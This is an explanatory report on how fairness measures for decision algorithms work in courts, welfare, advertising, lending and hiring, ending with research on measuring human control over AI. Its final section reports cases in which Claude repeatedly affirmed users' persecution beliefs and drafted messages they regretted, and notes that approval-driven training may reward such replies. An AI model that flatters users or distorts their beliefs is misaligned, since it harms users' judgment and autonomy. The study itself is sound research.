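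An invented example shows how the loss of accuracy can be so small. Suppose the Kansas programme moves 50 of its 500 places from white people just above the cutoff, 40% of whom would return to jail, to Black people just below it, 38% of whom would. Those 50 places then reach 19 people who would have returned to jail instead of 20. Rodolfa and colleagues expect a larger loss where a programme has room for many more people, or where outcomes are much harder to predict for one group than for another.

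These results support the view that engineers can meet a fairness condition, often with little loss. They also weaken the complaint that fairness rules waste welfare, at least for programmes that provide help. Equalizing false positive rates caused a large loss in the invented court with groups E and F, but there the decision was whom to jail. However, the tests used historical records and changed nobody's treatment. San Jose did run a four-month field trial in 2017, which confirmed that the model predicted violations accurately. That accuracy does not show whether tenants in poorer areas became safer, and Rodolfa and colleagues left longer-term outcomes to later research.

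### A health score with the wrong target

A model can pass a fairness test and still direct help to the wrong people if it predicts the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used program and found that it used patients' health costs as a proxy for their health needs. Black patients often have worse access to care, so less is spent on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

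Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients selected for extra care by more than half. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, a review that cites their figures, reports that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An ordinary audit could miss a bias of this size. Cost is the outcome in the records, so a score that predicted costs equally well for both races would count as calibrated. Adjusting thresholds to equalize error rates in predicting cost would not correct the bias. Finding it requires comparing the score with a different outcome, such as how many illnesses patients have. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes as much fairer and more accurate.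 It also notes that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

This case best supports the idea that formal work exposes hidden choices, since researchers could find the error only because the program had an explicit target. It also supports those who judge decisions by their consequences and had warned about bias in recorded outcomes. But the figures show only which patients the program would select, not whether those patients would become healthier. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare point out the key assumption that people with the greatest needs benefit most from the care programme. A patient in the last stage of an illness may need a lot of care but gain little from a programme meant to prevent hospital visits.

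### What Kentucky judges did with a risk score

The health program's output largely determined who was considered for help, but many American courts use risk scores only as advice to a judge. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. In June 2011 its legislature recommended that judges release people with low or moderate scores without money bail. In the months before, 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of them.

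Bail decisions matter a great deal to defendants. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes how a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied what judges did after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of that increase was gone by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also noticed judges overriding the tool's findings. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used reforms in Kentucky and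 Virginia as case studies and write that the effects of such tools depend heavily on how judges use them.

In Kentucky, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Judges in rural, mostly white counties became more lenient, while those in racially mixed urban areas changed less. In the passage that Narayanan quotes, Stevenson attributes the gap to these regional differences rather than to the score being more biased than the judges' own discretion. Kentucky is thus an example of the framing trap, in which designers make only part of a system fair, and auditing the score could not have revealed the gap.

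The economist Alex Albright used the 2011 law to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Judges already saw each defendant's risk level before the law, so only the recommendation was new. It applied to people who scored 13 points or fewer and not to those who scored 14. Lenient decisions rose by 50% just below this cutoff and did not change just above it. Albright thinks the recommendation made judges more willing to be lenient because the legislature would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

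Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The regional differences Stevenson found may account for some of this gap.

The strongest evidence for the critics of formalization comes from Kentucky. Judges made different decisions from the same predictions once the law attached advice to them, and the effect varied by county and faded over time. Kentucky also shows that a legislature can change decisions without improving a model. The people judges released because of the law benefited directly by avoiding jail, but a full account would also have to count missed hearings and new crimes.

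### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Kentucky's law aimed to reduce the use of jail, not to make a model fair. Amsterdam's Smart Check is a better test of fairness methods because the city tried to apply nearly all of them. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the model and its results from the city, and describe the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

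Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, catch more errors and save €2.4 million a year. They also knew the risks from a national system for detecting childcare benefit fraud, which had led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over it in 2021.

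Data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It also consulted its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

City staff first presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city. The council persuaded staff to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the project. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate, but the city went ahead with the project.

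Amsterdam also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
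| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row, the kind Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, but harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications it had already received, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants who deserved investigation and more to those who didn't, and doing the reverse for Western applicants. After that, the gap in wrongful flags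 nearly disappeared.

Unusually, the city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers. In 2023 it tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The table shows which groups each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, on earlier applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, on earlier applications | Nearly equal | Men |
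| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Before the pilot, the city stated in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost every sensitive trait. In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Chance could explain some of the reversal. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, the chance would be about one in thirty. A project manager told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and the team wanted another year of testing.

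The sources disagree about whether the model worked. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse suspects that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. According to the city's own summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The pilot could not easily settle the disagreement because, as Lighthouse Reports explains, the model fully replaced the old process, so there were no caseworkers' decisions from the same months to compare it with.

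In November 2023 the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, and the city council later agreed. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

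Smart Check's fairness metric improved in testing but worsened in the pilot, which is strong evidence against assuming that a model that passes a fairness test will stay fair in use. The city learned this by measuring, and stopped before the model reached more people. This is what Barocas and colleagues mean when they call such metrics diagnostics. Reweighting could not meet the Participation Council's objection, which was that the city should not use the algorithm on applicants at all. Its members wanted the city to address rising living costs and the distrust they faced.

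### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta has kept its fairness system running, and outsiders have tested it. Earlier research had shown that its ad software could deliver an ad mostly to people of one race or sex even when the advertiser had not asked for this. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to correct how it delivers housing ads.

The settlement sets a numerical target. Let *e* be a group's share of all the ads that Meta recently showed to people eligible to see a particular ad, and *d* the group's share of the times Meta showed that ad. The ad's variance is

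*V* = ½ Σ |*e* − *d*|,

where the sum covers all the groups. If women account for 50% of the first quantity and 60% of the second, the variance is 10%. Of the housing ads that Meta shows more than 1,000 times, 81% must have a variance by race of at most 10%. Meta meets the target by changing bids. It sells each space by automatic auction, and its system raises or lowers an advertiser's bid to shift who sees the ad.

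Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system by buying ads (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025). They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf, hair care, university courses and insurance, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget. The audiences were lists of North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex.

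The metric improved in all 18 pairs that measured race, from above 10% variance without the system to below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the target shares from the ads that used the system, so those ads may look closer to the target than they were. But the change in delivery is clear even without a target, because Black users made up 60% to 65% of the audience for the hair-care ad without the system and 43% to 44% with it.

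However, switching on Meta's system reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-care ad, both of the groups compared saw it less. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, because it achieves equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone. Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, based on splitting an ad's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less, so the loss came from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

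The settlement's metric would not reveal such a loss, because it counts how often Meta shows an ad, not how many people see it. Showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. Meta could also meet the target while exempting its largest campaigns. In a sample of political ads, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the times Meta showed an ad. They found that the settlement's terms allow Meta to exploit both gaps, but found no evidence that it exploits either.

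Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it has no legal target. When the researchers labelled the hair-care ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still made up 55% to 60% of the audience. This test used only one ad, so results might differ for other ads.

The Meta study supports judging decisions by their consequences. Meta met a precise condition and changed who saw the ads, but an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. It is unknown whether anyone found a better home as a result, because seeing an ad is several steps away from signing a lease and the tests did not use real housing ads.

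### Following people over time

None of these studies compared the same system with and without a fairness adjustment and then followed what happened to the people it affected. Albright's comparison around the cutoff comes close to an experiment, but it measured judges' decisions. Imana and colleagues ran experiments, but they measured who saw an ad. A field evaluation of the Kansas model was still under way when Rodolfa and colleagues wrote, and it examined the model's predictions.

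A randomized rollout could provide the missing evidence. Amsterdam could have randomly assigned each application to a caseworker, the original model or the reweighted model. Comparing the two models would have isolated the effect of the fairness adjustment, and comparing both with caseworkers would have shown whether to use a model at all. The city would have recorded wrongful investigations, delayed payments and debts for each group of applicants. In Kentucky, randomizing by county would make more sense, because a judge who sees recommendations for some defendants may start to treat others differently. The outcomes there would include days in jail, employment, missed hearings and new arrests.

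Such trials would have to be large and long. A hospital would need about 6,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that a corrected health score lowered the share of patients admitted each year from 20% to 18%. It would need about four times as many to detect a two-point difference in benefit between two equally large racial groups. The Kentucky reform looked far more successful in its first months than it did by 2016, so a trial that ended after a year could badly overstate the benefit.

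A trial could also test another use of the same money. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam council member, recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have used the Smart Check budget to hire more people to talk with the residents it was trying to reach.

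## What happened when fairness measures became legal duties?

Amsterdam chose its own fairness measure and was free to drop Smart Check when the results were disappointing. A bank or employer that must by law test for bias has less freedom, and it has a reason to look for the cheapest way to comply. Supporters of formal measures expect a legal duty to uncover problems that firms would otherwise ignore, while sceptics expect firms to produce an acceptable number and treat people much as before. The longest record of such duties comes from American lending, and researchers have also closely studied New York City's recent law on hiring software.

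### Lenders and their examiners

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other traits. Courts have recognized two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a group, when no business need justifies it.

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders try to avoid both. Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending, and nearly all the lenders had a required procedure for testing models. The team first judges how much a model could affect customers, then reviews its inputs, often sorting them into green, yellow and red lists, with red for banned inputs. Models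 used to decide who gets a loan, or at what price, also go through statistical tests for differences between groups. Outside mortgage lending, lenders usually have no record of an applicant's race, so they estimate it from surname and location.

Lenders test for bias mainly because regulators inspect them. American employment law relies on complaints from people who think they have suffered discrimination, but financial regulators routinely examine lenders whether or not anyone suspects a problem. One bank's lawyer worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. A vendor said that nobody tests for bias out of kindness: "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." Another interviewee saw no regular testing in insurance and doubted that insurers would start unless required to. Voluntary testing can even increase a firm's legal risk, presumably because the results could become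 evidence against it.

Examiners expected lenders to test for disparities but did not say which disparities were too large. One lender compared a model's predictions with past default rates for each group, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the gaps between groups. That method would accept any disparity that past discrimination had helped to create. Another lender often skipped statistical tests on ordinary credit models because it was confident it could justify the models. Although the law covers more traits, lenders mostly tested for race and sex because examiners seemed satisfied with that.

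The interviews are good evidence of why lenders test, but weaker evidence of how well they test. Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, and interviewees may overstate the quality of their own compliance work. The study also did not measure whether the tests changed who received loans.

### The search for a less discriminatory algorithm

Disparate impact lawsuits against lenders follow the same pattern as those against employers. Even if the lender's model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting defaults, a rejected applicant can win by identifying an alternative that serves the need equally well with a smaller disparity. When the alternative is a model, lawyers and researchers call it a less discriminatory algorithm.

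Such alternatives often exist because different models can be equally accurate while approving different people. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. It has approved 400 from group A and 280 from group B, and has money for 100 more loans. It could lend to 100 people with long credit-card histories, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, or to 100 people with steady rent payments, 50 from each group. In both sets, 80 people would repay. A model that relies on card histories approves 48% of group A and 30% of group B. A model that relies on rent payments makes the same number of mistakes but approves 45% of group A and 33% of group B. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 12 at no cost to the bank.

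Most of the lenders in the interviews looked for alternatives by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. This can work for a simple formula, but a complex model can often reconstruct the missing input from the others. One engineer called the method "old school" and said it no longer works. A few instead trained thousands of models, kept those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best, and chose the one with the smallest disparity.

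Lenders did not always use a fairer model when one was found. Fair lending teams give advice, and executives may reject it and accept the legal risk. Some modellers refused to give up any performance. If the existing model scored 0.50 on a standard measure, they would reject an alternative that scored 0.49. One vendor thought this unjust, because lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it.

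Fear of disparate treatment claims also made it harder to reduce bias in lending models. Many lenders do not let the people who build models see data on race, or even the results of the bias tests. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model but could not find out what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its modellers a tool that estimated bias, but limited how often they could use it so that they could not work out applicants' race from its results. Many firms also avoided newer methods from fairness research because these use data on race during training, which they feared would count as disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading of the law, but a lender that follows it has little use for many of the methods that researchers have published since 2011.

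A court would also struggle to decide whether a proposed alternative is good enough. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, observe that once a lender has used a model, a court can measure how often it approved each group. But the court cannot reliably measure the model's accuracy on the same people, because loans take years to repay and no one learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. It might therefore check accuracy on the lender's older data and disparity on the new applicants. A rule that approved exactly the people who repaid in the old data, plus every new applicant, would pass both checks. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no disparity among the new applicants, but lending to all of them would cause the bank heavy losses.

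Less absurd models can fail in the same way if they fit old data too closely. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no measurement can settle the matter, and that courts should ask whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, considering, among other things, how simple it is compared with the original model. They also prove that finding an alternative can be computationally intractable in the worst case, but argue that this is unlikely to matter much in practice. When they randomly generated other models of the same type, some had smaller disparities on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance. A lender that only tried removing inputs one at a time would therefore have weak grounds for claiming that no better model was available.

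### New York's impact ratio

New York City wrote a specific calculation into its rules for hiring software. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

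The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths guideline used in federal employment law. New York requires no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't have to show that the tool can identify good workers.

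*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Of these, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If *s* of the *n* known members of a group advanced, and the group of *x* other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). The table adds 20 such applicants to the example and assumes they are all women.

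| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known applicants only | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Tool rejects all 20 others | 50 of 100 | 40 of 120 | 0.67 |
| Tool selects all 20 others | 50 of 100 | 60 of 120 | 1.00 |

In this extreme case, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else. Without adjusting for missing applicants, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

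Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, although an employer may interview only the top few. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 14 are men and six are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the published audit would include only the 0.92 figure.

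An audit may also use little or no data from the employer that publishes it. The rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, or to use test data when there are too few real records. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also do not specify whether an audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process around it. Auditing only the tool would be an example of the framing trap.

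### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore buy the same software but have different legal duties because they describe their hiring differently. A lender has less room to change its duties this way, because the law covers institutions that give credit to consumers, however they describe their decisions.

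For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software fell outside the law, or might have hidden the audit in an obscure part of its website. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York.

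The published ratios may also be unusually favourable. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditors' accounts are second-hand and the employers' motives are uncertain, but employers do have an incentive to hide bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation, while a low ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

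Gerchick and colleagues' finding that about half of audits contain a low ratio is compatible with the figure of nine out of 386, which counts individual ratios. An audit can report dozens of ratios, so even if few of them are low, many audits may contain at least one. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample.

The city did little to find out what employers were hiding. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department. That department had found one problem when it checked 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible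 problems at the same companies.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than follow up complaints. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. Their firm, DCI, sells audits under the law, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. The department refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Waiting for complaints makes little sense, because a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether software made the decision or whether the law covered it.

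The law may have changed employers' behaviour in one respect. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using automated tools even though the city had not punished anyone. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly people made the decisions instead, and the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

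### Duties without a fixed measure

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, resembles American lending law more than New York's law. It classes most software for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of this software to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Article 9 requires them to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system against metrics set in advance. Under strict conditions, the Act also lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which many American lenders believe they may not do when building a model.

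The Act does not specify which fairness metric to use or how large a gap is acceptable, so Amsterdam could not have used it to decide which of its four conflicting measures to equalize. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

Colorado's AI law of 2024 was similarly general. It required companies that develop or use high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it in August 2025, before any company had to comply.

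The lending interviews suggest that a general duty can produce very different results. Without detailed instructions, some lenders experimented with better ways to find less discriminatory models, which a fixed list of approved methods might have ruled out. Others did very little. One engineer said many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of a search, to satisfy the regulator. Clear guidance, by contrast, spread one method widely. After the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises many lenders, indicated that lenders could estimate race from surname and location, many did so. The guidance also gave them a reason not to ask borrowers directly, so the tests now depend on guesses about race.

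A capable inspector matters more for a general duty than for a precise one, because someone has to judge whether a firm's choices were reasonable. But New York's experience shows that a duty to carry out a precise calculation also needs a capable inspector.

### When the government withdraws its support

Inspectors answer to governments, and American policy on disparate impact changed sharply after Donald Trump returned to office. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) first said in a memo that it would stop examining lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. The agency then said in its spring 2026 report to Congress that it was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

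In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The agency had never taken this position, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports. The rule took effect on 21 July. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

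Other parts of the government also moved away from enforcing disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, gave up disparate impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). A federal memo from June argues that enforcing disparate impact contradicts the employment section of the 1964 Civil Rights Act (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*).

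Lenders can still calculate the same ratio, but a low one no longer leads to trouble with a federal examiner. Examinations were the main reason lenders tested for disparities, so the policy removed their most effective incentive to test. Black and colleagues finished their interviews before the rule, so they could not observe whether lenders then cut back on testing.

The legal question is still open. A federal agency's rule cannot change the Act, and courts have consistently found that the Act prohibits disparate impact. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to challenge the rule on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such case.

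Political change can also strengthen a neglected rule. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection more money, staff and technical expertise. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. But it mostly warns about prices and subscriptions. More money for the department also does not limit employers' freedom to decide that Local Law 144 does not apply to them.

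### What weak rules leave behind

Defenders of these laws can point out that fair lending law led banks to employ people to look for discrimination, and that some of these employees pushed for better models than the law clearly required. One lawyer used each new settlement with a regulator to argue that her own company should raise its standards. Lenders that keep such staff could resume testing quickly if federal policy changed again.

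Local Law 144 created a market for auditors and the first sizeable public collection of results from commercial hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues compiled the audits into an open dataset, which revealed the missing applicants and the random scores. The Comptroller's staff reviewed companies that researchers had found in the same way. Even the audits that employers withheld suggest that the duty had some force, because a firm would have little reason to hide results that could not hurt it.

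Published numbers can also support lawsuits, which do not depend on a regulator's priorities. Courts are now deciding how far existing law covers hiring software. According to Mills, *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a company that sells such software can face discrimination claims. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether a job applicant's score counts as a consumer report, a category that includes credit reports and gives people certain rights to information. However, neither case depends on Local Law 144, and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. The lenders' accounts also suggest that the threat of a lawsuit changes daily practice less than regular inspections do.

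New York has no central archive of its bias audits, and employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their dataset because it disappeared from its website before they saved a proper copy. They recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish it and keep the earlier versions.

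## Can collective human control be defined and measured?

New York's impact ratio has weaknesses, but anyone with complete records can calculate it. There is not yet a comparable measure of people's collective control over their institutions. Researchers have recently proposed several ways to define or measure parts of it, from ratings of single conversations with an AI assistant to statistics about a country's economy and culture.

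### What a measure would have to capture

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the outcome is not already certain. It lists four requirements. If a city hands its bus network to an AI system, residents who want to stay in control must first be able to set goals for the network and change them later. Second, they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, so that someone notices when a neighbourhood loses its buses and can restore them. Third, their representatives need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which ten officials would lack if they had to review 50,000 timetable changes a day. Fourth, the goals of each part must fit the goals of the whole. For example, a contractor paid per passenger may drop the quiet routes that elderly people depend on.

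These requirements do not produce a score, but they show what a score could miss. For example, a survey might find every passenger satisfied in a city that can no longer change its bus routes. Control also exists at several levels, so residents could lose control of the timetable while still controlling the transport budget.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A low measure of influence in one year cannot show that the loss is permanent. Two cities could have equally little say over their buses today, but one can cancel its contract next year, while the other has sold its depots and dismissed everyone who knew how to run them.

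### Rating 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* is the first large study to use real data. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain wrote it while at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. They worked with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had also helped write the argument that humanity could be gradually disempowered.

On one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, an AI assistant could disempower someone who is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. It could wrongly convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment for her that fails to express her view. Losing a skill or deferring to someone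 else does not automatically count as disempowerment. A traveller who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered by that loss alone.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who keeps asking what to text a partner and sends whatever Claude writes risks acting against their own values, even if the messages happen to be sincere.

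The researchers started with 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability and dependence on AI.

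| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability | about 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | below 1% |

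Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer than severe potential for distorted beliefs, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. In some of the worst cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' stories of being watched and persecuted. In others, users sent messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted sending them. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

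To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Picking one of the four levels at random would come within one level 50% to 75% of the time, so the 96% is less impressive than it looks. Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often Opus wrongly rates an ordinary conversation as severe. If it did so in one of every 2,000 conversations that week, about 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases of distorted belief would be false. Other errors would make the rates too low. In a test, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations it should have kept, and users who regret taking advice may never return to mention it. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat the rates as precise.

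The trend data come from more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the mix of conversations in the sample may also have changed, because people complain less about simple errors as models improve, and personal conversations then make up more of the feedback.

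Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average only when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. Training models to win approval could therefore encourage disempowering replies. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite such replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the test did not show this effect, though it remains plausible.

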